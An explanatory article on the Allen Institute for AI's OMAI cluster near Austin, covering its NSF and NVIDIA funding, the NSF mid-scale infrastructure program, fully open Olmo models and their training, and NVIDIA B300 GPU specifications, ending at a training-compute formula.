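# Ai2's OMAI computing cluster for open AI models

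## What Ai2 switched on in May 2026

On 7 May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, announced that it had started using a new AI computing cluster near Austin, Texas. The cluster runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, and Cirrascale Cloud Services manages it for the institute. Ai2 plans to use it to train AI models for scientific research, and to publish each model with the data and code used to build it. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire called the launch the first big milestone of Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a larger project that Ai2 leads. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA jointly fund the project.

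The $152 million reported with the news is the budget of the whole project, which GeekWire describes as a five-year initiative, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA. Ai2's launch post, *Open by design* (2026), could be misread as giving that figure as the price of the computers, because it recalls the $152 million award and then says that this investment "is becoming operational". The cluster is one part of what the money covers. When NSF announced the award in August 2025, it also listed research teams at four universities and training for the AI workforce. NVIDIA counts software as well as machines in its contribution. The launch post gives no separate price for the cluster.

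The post also credits OMAI with several finished models, at least three of which came out before Ai2 announced that the cluster was running. Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, lists Molmo 2 as released in December 2025 and the other two in March 2026.

### The institute and its models

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and Ai2's *About us* still presents its work as a continuation of his vision. Ai2 is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law. It had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, when its chief executive left and Peter Clark, a founding member, became interim CEO.

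Ai2 publishes a lot for an institute of its size. Hugging Face, the website where much of the AI field shares its models, hosts more than 900 models and 1,200 datasets from Ai2. Ai2 (2026) reports more than 50 million downloads since spring 2024. Listing every variant separately inflates these counts (the Olmo 3 family alone contains fourteen models), but they still show that people outside the institute download a lot of its work.

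Three families of models matter for OMAI. Olmo models work with text, answering questions, writing code and reasoning through problems. Molmo models are vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as words, and *Molmo2* (2026) extended them to video. MolmoAct models control robots. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes the first, which takes images from several cameras and an instruction in ordinary language. It then produces a representation of the scene, a trace of the planned movement, and finally the commands for the robot. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes its successor, which works on three quite different robot bodies in the low to medium price range.

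### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or more often "weights". Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Before training, developers cut text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate. Each adjustment is a training step, and training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more. Anyone with the file of weights and a big enough computer can run the model.

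Each step takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which do not depend on one another. AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them made by NVIDIA, because a GPU can do many multiplications at the same time. One GPU is far too slow to train a large model, so engineers connect many into a cluster and split the work between them. The OMAI cluster adds to the ones Ai2 already had. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, a post from October 2026, mentions thousands of NVIDIA GPUs of three types, in clusters of between 88 and 1,024 GPUs.

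*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took for a 32-billion-parameter model, so it is a good worked example.

The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model is trained on a huge and varied body of text. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 9.5 days on 512 of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, which together took about two and a half days. In midtraining, the team trained two copies of the model in parallel on 100 billion tokens of harder material, such as mathematics and code, and merged the results. It then trained the model on long documents so that it could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

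Post-training turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. Ai2's recipe has three parts. The model first imitates examples of good answers, then trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers, many of which a program can check. All this took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

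The total was about 56 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, Ettinger and colleagues price it at $2.75 million, which matches the cost of running 1,024 GPUs for the whole period. That is small next to $152 million, but it covers only one application of a recipe that already worked and leaves out most of the cost of research, including the experiments that led to the recipe. It also excludes the further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs that Ai2's *Olmo 3* post reports for the improved Olmo 3.1 Think.

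During training, developers regularly save a copy of all the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. They usually use checkpoints to restart a run after a crash, which happens now and then on a thousand GPUs. Most companies never publish their checkpoints, but Ai2 does, and much of the case for OMAI depends on that practice.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a closed model. Customers send it text over the internet and receive answers, but Anthropic keeps the weights. Closed models are the strongest available. In issue *AI #195* of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi recommends Fable 5.2 for the "hardest and most complex tasks". A scientist can use such a model but can't look inside it or keep a fixed copy to repeat an experiment years later.

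Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) defines an open-weight model as a trained model that developers can download and run on their own hardware. Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example. Anyone can also train it further for their own purposes. But Alibaba has not revealed the data it pretrained Qwen 3 on, and for the 32-billion-parameter size it released only the finished model, without the base model from before post-training.

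Olmo 3 is fully open: Ai2 published the weights along with the means of making them. It is not alone in this. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus are fully open too. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released several things that open-weight developers usually keep back:

- the roughly 6 trillion tokens of its pretraining mix, and the pool of about 9 trillion tokens from which it chose them
- the data for the later stages, down to the example answers, the preference pairs and the reinforcement-learning problems
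- the intermediate checkpoints
- the programs for cleaning data, training the model and scoring it, including one that removes test questions from the training data
- the logs of the training runs

Few university groups could process 6 trillion tokens, so Ai2 also offers a sample of 150 billion.

Ettinger and colleagues give a good reason why people outside large labs might need all this, which is to check whether test scores are reliable. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and outsiders can't check this directly with an open-weight model. This has already made research on reinforcement learning harder to interpret. In some experiments on open-weight models, meaningless rewards improved scores about as much as correct ones did. Ettinger and colleagues point to contamination as a cause, because a model that has seen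 the test during midtraining may need little further training to recall it. For their own reinforcement-learning experiments, they removed overlaps between the practice problems and the earlier training data, which they could do because they had both.

Public data also lets people trace an answer to its possible sources. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool does this by linking parts of a model's output to the training data. A matching passage is a clue to where the model may have picked something up, but it takes an experiment to show that the passage caused the answer. Ai2's claim that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why" is therefore too strong.

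Researchers have also used the checkpoints to study how models change during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines how well a model's internal states predict activity in the two halves of the human brain. It found that a difference between left and right emerges during training along with the model's command of the formal side of language. The researchers used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens into training, and wrote that they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints for the purpose. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3, beginning at step 0, before any training.

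Both studies also used Pythia, an older suite of models with public checkpoints, so Ai2 is not the only source of such models. But Pythia dates from 2023, and models have changed a lot since. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and checkpoints from throughout training, to give researchers a more modern equivalent.

Full openness doesn't reduce quality much at the same model size. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B. It scored lower than Qwen on logic puzzles (80.1 to 88.3) and on one of the coding tests (83.3 to 90.2). These are Ai2's own evaluations, but they include many results that don't favour Ai2.

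The larger gap is between Olmo and open-weight models with far more parameters. Beam, which the company Reflection AI presented in October 2026 as an open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters, while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Help Net Security reported that Beam still trailed the best open models on coding tests. Ai2 intends to train larger models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software that Ai2 designed for models in the trillion-parameter range and is using for the next generation of Olmo.

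### What Ai2 wants the cluster for

NSF justifies funding OMAI by saying that building and studying powerful models has become too expensive for university laboratories, which limits the questions academic researchers can take up. Under OMAI, one institute is supposed to do the expensive training and give away everything it produces. Ai2 says the aim is to enable the AI community to "inspect, reproduce, and innovate", and that others will be able to reuse and extend each training run done on the new machines.

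Ai2's clusters serve about 150 internal researchers, according to its October 2026 post on scheduling. Most scientists outside the institute will therefore use OMAI by downloading files, although the word "infrastructure" in the project's name may suggest a national supercomputer where scientists apply for time.

NSF and Ai2 name three scientific fields: materials science, biology and energy. NSF expects models trained on scientific data and literature to help researchers get through published work faster, write code and connect new findings with old ones. The initial applications it lists are discovering new materials, predicting what proteins do and fixing core weaknesses in today's language models.

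The last of these is research on AI itself, which may be the larger part of the project. Ai2 (2025) said from the beginning that the award would serve both "the science of AI and AI for science". A week before the launch, Clark told Ai2's blog that OMAI was a big part of the effort to understand how models behave and make them more reliable. He treated AI for scientific discovery as a separate priority, citing Asta, a set of Ai2 tools that help scientists search the literature and form hypotheses.

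The work that Ai2 credited to OMAI at the launch fits that description. It includes models that understand video and point at objects, a more efficient design for language models, and a method for training search agents. None of it is specific to materials, proteins or energy. Ai2 said in the same post that the Olmo team was now asking scientific communities what would be useful to them, so the project's work on particular sciences was still at the consultation stage in May 2026.

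## The $152 million award

NSF and NVIDIA announced on 14 August 2025 that they would support OMAI, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA. Ai2 won the federal money from NSF in a competition, and that award has a public record and an end date. NVIDIA has published much less about its share, which is at least partly equipment.

### What each funder provides

NVIDIA says its support includes its AI Enterprise software and HGX B300 systems, which are the servers in the new cluster. It doesn't give a price for either or say what else the support might include. NSF and Ai2 don't say in their announcements how much of the $77 million is hardware, how much is software, or whether any of it is cash.

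Press reports don't establish how much of NVIDIA's $77 million is funding and how much is infrastructure. GeekWire wrote in August 2025 that the two funders would provide $152 million "in funding and infrastructure", which would be true even if NSF gave all the funding and NVIDIA all the infrastructure. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* credits NVIDIA with both, but gives no amounts and no source. NVIDIA names only equipment and software, so these most likely account for the bulk of its contribution.

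The difference matters because Ai2 can't pay salaries or electricity bills with servers. It also affects what the figure means, because a company that gives away its own products usually values them at about their selling price, which may be far more than they cost to make.

The two contributions also seem to be formally separate. HigherGov, a website that republishes US government award data, lists no non-federal money under the NSF award. NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), the call for proposals that Ai2 answered, prohibited applicants from including voluntary contributions, whether their own or their partners', in the budget. They could describe what partners would provide, but not put a dollar value on it. The call also excluded projects with a total cost of $100 million or more. NSF therefore presumably approved OMAI as a $75 million project, with NVIDIA's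 contribution counted separately.

Under the call, the $75 million could be spent on equipment, software, large datasets and the staff needed to complete a project. Ai2 said in 2025 that the combined funding would go mainly toward computing power. GeekWire later described the cluster as funded by both NVIDIA and NSF, so some federal money has probably gone into it even though NVIDIA provides the servers. A cluster also needs space, power, cooling and people to maintain it. Some of the combined funding supports research teams at four universities, but the announcements don't give the amount.

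### Mid-scale research infrastructure

NSF's share comes from the second track of its Mid-scale Research Infrastructure program, known as RI-2. The program fills a gap between two older ones, one for instruments costing a few million dollars and one for major facilities such as observatories and research ships. In 2017 Congress told NSF to develop a strategy for projects in between. NSF asked researchers for ideas and received nearly 200, with a combined cost of about $10 billion.

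NSF's *Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction Account (MREFC)* explains the current limits on award size. Track 1 awards start at $4 million, and RI-2 awards start at $20 million. NSF raised the upper limit for RI-2 from $70 million to $100 million in fiscal year 2021 to match a change in the legal definition of a major facility. RI-2 awards can last up to five years and are paid from NSF's construction account, which is separate from its account for ordinary research.

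Most RI-2 projects are physical instruments. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists ten awards since 2020, including $32.7 million for a high-magnetic-field beamline at Cornell University and $90.8 million for a compact X-ray laser at Arizona State University. A few are more like OMAI, such as a $38.4 million data system for social science at the University of Michigan. OMAI is the fourth largest of the ten. SiliconANGLE's *NSF and Nvidia partner develop fully open AI models* (2025) reports that an NSF official called OMAI the agency's first major investment in the software infrastructure for AI-driven science.

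OMAI was the only winner in its round. In its call for proposals, NSF anticipated making two to five awards worth $150 million to $200 million in total. It made one, worth $75 million, and expects to make no more in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. The budget request doesn't explain the shortfall, so the single award may reflect tight budgets as much as the strength of Ai2's proposal.

NSF said in its call that it would not use this program to support "broadly provisioned high-performance computing resources", meaning general-purpose supercomputers that many researchers share. This helps explain why OMAI's award abstract defines the infrastructure not as the cluster, which is the equipment for making it, but as a series of open models and the software interfaces that scientists need to use and modify them.

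The program also pays only for building infrastructure. It excludes later operations and maintenance, and any scientific research beyond checking that the finished product works. This division is harder to apply to a family of models that Ai2 has promised to keep updating than to a telescope, which astronomers start using once it is built. Training a new model is presumably construction, and so perhaps are the experiments needed to find a good training recipe. Running a service for scientists after the award ends would be operations.

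NSF uses 10 percent of a project's construction cost per year as a high-end estimate for operations. For OMAI that would be $7.5 million a year, based on NSF's share alone. RI-2 doesn't accept applications to renew its projects, so Ai2 would need to find this money elsewhere. Other parts of NSF could contribute. NSF requires the directorate that sponsors a project to confirm that it has an adequate operating plan, and to commit to any extra operating costs needed to get the scientific benefit.

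### The agreement and the money committed so far

The award, No. 2413244, is a cooperative agreement. Under US law, a federal agency makes a grant when it expects to leave most of the work to the recipient, and a cooperative agreement when it expects to be substantially involved. Both require annual reports, but an RI-2 agreement involves much more supervision.

Much of that supervision begins before the award. Applicants send a letter of intent and a short preliminary proposal, and NSF invites only the best applicants to write a full proposal. Outside experts review both proposals, and NSF may visit the applicants or bring them in to answer questions. NSF and the applicant must also agree on a Project Execution Plan, which sets out the work, schedule, budget and risks. NSF also commissions independent cost estimates.

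Once the project is running, NSF can ask for extra reports, hold periodic reviews and visit the site. A program officer from a relevant research directorate and an official from the office that manages awards oversee each project together. NSF varies the amount of oversight by project, and it sometimes stops a project. In 2025 it terminated the largest RI-2 award, $91.8 million for an airborne radar, saying the results did not match the project's goals and spending.

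NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, gives a start date of 15 August 2025 and an end date of 31 July 2030. It lists an estimated total of $75 million, but as of June 2026 NSF had obligated (legally committed) $18,113,644, or about 24 percent. That figure was essentially unchanged from November 2025.

NSF pays out long awards in increments. An even split over five years would be $15 million a year, and the first commitment was slightly more than that. As of June 2026, NSF had not yet committed the other $56.9 million it expected to provide, and the call makes funding subject to availability. For fiscal year 2027, NSF asked Congress for $30 million for the whole RI-2 track. It plans no new awards, so that money would presumably go to projects it has already chosen, including OMAI.

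NSF also lists a companion record, *Governing Cooperative Agreement* (No. 2544856), with the same dates and a value of $1. It appears to be an umbrella agreement that sets the terms, while No. 2413244 provides the money.

### What Ai2 has promised to deliver

The abstract in the federal award record commits the project to:

- a series of open models that handle text along with other kinds of data, such as images, graphs and tables
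- updates to keep those models current with recent scientific publications
- open-source interfaces through which scientists can use, extend and modify the models
- documentation for research and teaching
- training for early-career researchers

Ai2 plans to eventually offer all this to researchers free or at low cost, much as code repositories and scientific digital libraries do. NSF named research on materials and proteins in its announcement, and the abstract adds weather models.

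Keeping the models current may be the hardest of these promises. A language model learns from fixed training data, so its developers have to keep collecting new papers and either train the model on them or give it a way to search them. SiliconANGLE reports that Ai2 plans to add new literature continuously.

The abstract emphasizes fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. A materials scientist might fine-tune an OMAI model on measurements from her field. Noah A. Smith, who leads the project, told reporters in 2025 that Ai2 doesn't believe in "general-purpose, one-size-fits-all" AI, and that customization matters especially in science. A scientific advisory committee was to help Ai2 decide which research communities to serve first.

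The abstract gives no numbers for these promises, such as how many models Ai2 will release, how large they will be or how well they should perform. Ai2 could therefore meet the commitments in the abstract with models of very different sizes and quality. The execution plan is probably more specific, since NSF requires it to include a budget and schedule.

Ai2 has given one target date. At the time of the award, it expected to release the first major model about 18 months into the project, which is February 2027 counting from the official start. It also expected to release datasets, code and evaluations along the way. By December 2026, two months before the target date, Ai2 had already released several models that it credits to OMAI.

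### The investigators and universities

Smith is the principal investigator, responsible to NSF for the scientific and technical direction of the work. He is senior director of natural language processing research at Ai2. At the University of Washington, he is a professor of computer science and the first vice provost for artificial intelligence.

NSF allows up to four co-principal investigators on a proposal, and OMAI has four. Each leads a university team:

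| Co-principal investigator | University |
|---|---|
| Hannaneh Hajishirzi | University of Washington |
| Travis Mandel | University of Hawai'i at Hilo |
| Samuel Carton | University of New Hampshire |
| Sarah Dreier | University of New Mexico |

Hajishirzi also worked at Ai2 when NSF made the award, so the project's leadership overlapped heavily between the institute and the University of Washington. Ai2 lists all four on its project page, which also includes releases from March 2026, when some of the institute's top researchers left for Microsoft. The page names a project manager and an operations manager, both at Ai2, and mentions scientific and technical advisory boards.

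The announcements name the universities' team leaders but don't describe each university's tasks or budget. Ai2 must have told NSF what each university would do, because the call required applicants to list every partner institution and its role. Ai2 has overall responsibility and pays the partners through subawards, which are smaller agreements under the main one.

Training students is probably an important part of what the universities in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico do for the project, though they may well contribute research too. All three states take part in EPSCoR, an NSF program for states that have historically received little federal research money. The call for proposals required student training and encouraged a wide geographic spread, including institutions in EPSCoR states. NSF also said that OMAI would support training beyond the traditional technology hubs.

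### The link to the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which sets out the Trump administration's policy on AI. Two of its priorities are using AI to speed up science and ensuring that the United States produces the leading open models. OMAI fits both, as its funders said. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work". GeekWire went further and described OMAI as part of the plan.

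But Ai2 proposed the project long before the plan existed. NSF published the call in March 2023. Letters of intent were due on 15 May, preliminary proposals on 20 June and full proposals on 18 December of that year, about 19 months before the White House released its plan. NSF required the full proposals to keep roughly the same scope and cost as the preliminary ones, so the outline of OMAI must date from the first half of 2023. The award number, 2413244, is consistent with this, because NSF proposal numbers begin with two digits for the fiscal year, and fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023.

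The award abstract cites and links to the Action Plan, so this passage must have been added later. The long wait was normal for the program. NSF had warned applicants that a decision would take about two years and told them to plan for a start on 1 April 2025. OMAI began four and a half months after that date.

The plan could still have helped at the final step. RI-2 awards need authorization from the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, and the board authorized OMAI's round in July 2025, the same month the plan came out. That timing is consistent with the plan making approval easier, but also with it giving officials a convenient way to present a project that reviewers already favoured.

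## The B300 machines near Austin

NVIDIA is providing HGX B300 systems for OMAI (Peddie mistakenly calls them "HDX B3-100"). Each system contains a board with eight GPUs, and server manufacturers build the rest of the machine around it. NVIDIA also sells a complete server with the same eight GPUs, the DGX B300, and some of the specifications below come from that version.

### One GPU

The GPU on these boards is the Blackwell Ultra, or B300. It consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as big as chip-making equipment can print. The connection between them carries 10 terabytes (TB) per second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one processor.

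The GPU has 288 GB of memory in the same package, 3.6 times as much as an H100. NVIDIA says it can move up to 8 TB per second in and out of that memory, so it could read all of it about 28 times a second.

Most of the arithmetic happens in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single instruction. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying very large grids, which software cuts into small ones. The usual unit of speed is the petaflop, a quadrillion (10¹⁵) additions or multiplications per second. A B300 in an HGX server reaches 2.25 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, 4.5 with 8-bit numbers and 13.5 with 4-bit numbers.

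Those figures are much lower than the ones in NVIDIA's table, which lists 36 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for an HGX B300. That number is for all eight GPUs with sparsity, a technique in which developers set two of every four numbers to zero so that the GPU can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so the relevant speed is the "dense" one, which is half as high at 16 and 8 bits. At 16 bits, that is 18 petaflops for all eight GPUs, or 2.25 per GPU. NVIDIA also advertises 15 petaflops of dense 4-bit arithmetic per chip, but that speed applies to the version in its larger GB300 systems.

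### Number precision

A 16-bit number can represent 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so the B300 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. However, shorter numbers also produce larger rounding errors.

Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.0342. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for training, it becomes about 0.03418, an error of less than 0.1 percent. The 4-bit format's only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so software first has to divide the weight by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, the weight becomes 3.42, which rounds to 3, and the GPU later reads it back as 0.03, an error of 12 percent. A common 8-bit format with the same factor can store 3.5, which gives 0.035 and an error of about 2 percent.

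NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits the damage by giving every block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, with another factor for the whole grid. An unusually large number then affects the rounding of only the 15 others in its block. With the block factors included, each number takes about 4.5 bits, so NVFP4 reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 8-bit numbers, instead of 2. NVIDIA reports that accuracy often stays within about 1 percent of the 8-bit result, but that claim covers only running finished models.

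Training is more sensitive to rounding, because each step changes the weights only slightly. Near 0.0342, bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart, so if a training step adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to the old value. Developers therefore usually do the large multiplications in low precision but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. The B300's big advantage in 4-bit arithmetic will help Ai2 train models only if it can use 4-bit numbers for those multiplications without making the models worse.

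### Three generations compared

Ai2 runs H100, B200 and B300 GPUs. The figures below are per GPU and come from NVIDIA's H100 specifications and its tables for eight-GPU boards and servers, with totals divided by eight where necessary. All speeds are for dense computation.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | about 8 TB/s |
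| 16-bit speed | 0.99 petaflops | 2.25 petaflops | 2.25 petaflops |
| 8-bit speed | 1.98 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops |
| 4-bit speed | none | 9 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| 64-bit speed | 0.067 petaflops | 0.037 petaflops | 0.00125 petaflops |
| Links inside the server, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Network between servers, both directions | 0.1 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |

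The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but it has 60 percent more memory and twice the network bandwidth. It also computes exponentials about twice as fast, which helps with attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. At 16 and 8 bits, the B300 is a little more than twice as fast as the H100, which Ai2 used to train Olmo 3.

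NVIDIA's published memory figures differ slightly. Its HGX table gives 2.1 TB for eight B300s, but eight times 288 GB is 2.3 TB. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Ai2's technical report on its new training software, records 275,040 mebibytes, or 288 GB, for each GPU that Ai2's engineers inspected. Eight of them come to 2.1 TB if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, so NVIDIA's table probably uses binary units. The bandwidth figures also differ slightly, with NVIDIA's DGX B300 datasheet giving 62 TB/s for eight GPUs, or 7.75 TB/s each.

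### Why memory limits training

A B300 can do 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory can deliver only about 4 trillion 16-bit numbers in that time. To keep the tensor cores busy, the GPU has to use each number in about 560 operations.

Multiplying large grids easily meets that requirement, because each number in one grid is multiplied by many numbers in the other. For two grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the GPU does about 2,700 operations for each number it reads or writes. When it adds two lists, it reads two numbers and writes a third for every addition, so memory limits the speed and faster tensor cores would make no difference. Training involves a lot of both kinds of work.

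More memory per GPU also helps, because a model can be spread over fewer GPUs, which usually means less traffic between them. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Four hold the 16-bit weight and its gradient, which is the direction and size of the correction computed from the latest batch of text. Another four hold a 32-bit copy of the weight, and the last eight hold two running averages used to determine how far to move it. A model the size of Olmo 3 32B therefore needs about 512 GB, before counting the intermediate results of each step. Seven H100s or two B300s could hold that much.

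### From server to cluster

Inside an HGX B300 server, NVIDIA's NVLink connections and switch chips let every GPU communicate directly with the other seven. Each GPU has 18 links, which together carry about 900 GB/s in each direction. NVIDIA's figure of 1.8 TB/s counts both directions. Ai2's engineers found all 18 links on the B300s they inspected.

Traffic to other servers goes through network cards. Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 2OU Systems*, a datasheet for one server of this type, lists eight cards that each run at up to 800 gigabits per second, enough for 100 GB per second in each direction for each GPU. NVIDIA offers the network as either InfiniBand, which was designed for supercomputers, or a version of Ethernet.

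A B300 can therefore exchange data about nine times as fast with its own memory as with another GPU in the same server, and about nine times as fast with that GPU as with one in a different server. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the 16-bit gradients take up 64 GB. At full speed, one GPU could send them to another in the same server in 0.07 seconds, but would need 0.64 seconds to send them to a different server. Training software divides this traffic among all the network cards and sends some gradients while the GPUs are still computing others, which can hide much of the delay but usually not all of it.

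Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, put even more load on the links. The sub-networks are often on different GPUs, which have to exchange tokens repeatedly during every training step. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the team training Soofi S on up to 512 B200s kept each group of GPUs that had to exchange tokens inside a single server, because the network between servers was slower. Ai2 faces the same problem, since it designed its new training software for mixture-of-experts models.

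GPUs also have to stay in step, so one late GPU holds up all the others. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on an earlier generation of its models, describes an example. The training program is written in Python, which occasionally pauses to clear unused memory. Each GPU runs its own copy of the program, and the copies paused at different times. In a test on eight servers, this made training slower and less steady, and the problem grows with the number of GPUs. The Olmo team fixed it by making all the copies pause together.

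NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Rubin, improves memory bandwidth more than 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's preliminary figures are 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.75 times the B300's, and 4 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.8 times the B300's. NVIDIA is already increasing Rubin production, so Ai2's newest machines will soon be a generation behind.

### What Blackwell Ultra gave up

Conventional scientific simulations, such as weather models and quantum chemistry calculations, often use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. A simulation may run for millions of steps, each starting from the previous result, so small rounding errors can build up. Training a language model tolerates much more error. Each step uses a different sample of text, so the adjustments to the model are noisy anyway, and later steps can correct earlier errors.

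NVIDIA designed Blackwell Ultra accordingly. Eight B200s can do 296 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but eight B300s can do only 10 trillion. On this measure, a B300 is about 30 times slower than a B200 and more than 50 times slower than an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that NVIDIA increased 4-bit speed by sacrificing performance on 64-bit arithmetic and 8-bit integers (8-bit floating-point numbers, the kind in the table, are unaffected). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that the B300 has "essentially no FP64 performance" (FP64 is the standard 64-bit format) and considers it optimized for running finished models.

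This tradeoff is reasonable for OMAI because the project's purpose is to build models. But scientists sometimes use simulations to generate training data, for example on the properties of materials. Ai2 would do better to run simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic on its H100s.

### The site and its operator

GeekWire places the cluster "outside of Austin", and the announcements don't name the building. Cirrascale also operates Jupiter, an older Ai2 cluster of 1,024 H100s in Austin, so the two may share a site. Cirrascale provisions and manages the OMAI hardware, according to *Cirrascale Powers Ai2’s $152M Push for Open, Scientific AI at National Scale* (LaPan, 2025). It also sells hosted access to Ai2's models.

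Supermicro probably built the servers. Ai2 said in August 2025 that Supermicro would supply its "platforms" for the project, but the launch post in May 2026 mentions only NVIDIA and Cirrascale. The B300s that Ai2's engineers inspected have the device name "B300 SXM6 AC", in which "AC" probably means air-cooled.

Ai2 has described Jupiter in more detail, which gives some idea of how Cirrascale runs a cluster for the institute. Each cabinet holds five servers and has its own power and cooling. Water cools the air, which circulates in a closed loop. The data center uses 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, a ratio known as power usage effectiveness. Jupiter's servers share a storage system from the company WEKA, with 1 petabyte of fast solid-state drives and 5 petabytes of hard disks. The B300 machines in the July inspection also used WEKA storage.

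A new cluster needs testing before it is reliable. On Jupiter and on Augusta, a cluster that Ai2 used at Google Cloud, engineers found problems such as badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order in the communication software. Faults continue after testing because GPUs fail more often than most other hardware. Before each job, Ai2's software runs a simple multiplication on the assigned GPUs. If a GPU fails, the software takes its server out of service and moves the job elsewhere. Ai2 described this routine for its older clusters, but it probably uses it on the new one too.

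### How many GPUs

Ai2 hasn't published the number of GPUs in the OMAI cluster, and it isn't in NVIDIA's or Cirrascale's announcements either. In its launch post, Ai2 says only that the cluster prioritizes effective use "rather than relying on raw scale". That might suggest a modest size, but an institute with far less money than the big AI companies would say the same about almost any cluster.

The best evidence for the number of OMAI machines is Ai2's October 2026 statement that its clusters range from 88 to 1,024 GPUs. If the OMAI machines form one of these clusters, there are between 11 and 128 servers, with eight GPUs each.

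Jupiter has exactly 1,024 GPUs, and *MolmoAct2* still described it that way in May 2026, so Jupiter alone could account for the top of the range. That makes 1,024 a poor estimate of the B300 cluster's size. Ai2 put its total in the "thousands", which suggests that it has roughly a thousand or more GPUs besides Jupiter's, but these include its B200s and perhaps other H100s. Augusta had 1,280 H100s, in 160 servers of eight. This is more than the current maximum, so Ai2 has presumably given up or reduced Augusta since, unless the October figures leave it out.

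The July inspection covered four servers with a total of 32 B300s. According to the same technical report, Ai2 measured training speed on larger groups of these servers, so it had more than 32 B300s in all. Dividing the $152 million budget by the price of one server would give far too high a count, because the budget covers much more than servers.

Ai2 also hasn't published the cluster's power use, but NVIDIA's specifications allow a rough estimate. Each generation of GPU has needed more power. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 700 watts for an H100, and its *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives up to 1,000 for a B200 on an HGX board. The most powerful version of Blackwell Ultra can draw 1,400. NVIDIA lists about 14 kilowatts for a server with eight B300s, close to the 14.3 it lists for the B200 version. At that rate, 11 servers would need about 0.15 megawatts and 128 would need 1.8. If the site is as efficient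 as Jupiter's, cooling and other overheads would raise the totals to about 0.18 and 2.2 megawatts. These figures assume servers at full load and leave out storage and network switches.

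## How large a model the cluster can train

The length of a training run depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how fast the GPUs can do it. AI developers usually estimate the arithmetic with a short formula:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. A dense model such as Olmo 3 uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model often uses less than a tenth of them. The last term is the number of tokens the model is trained on.

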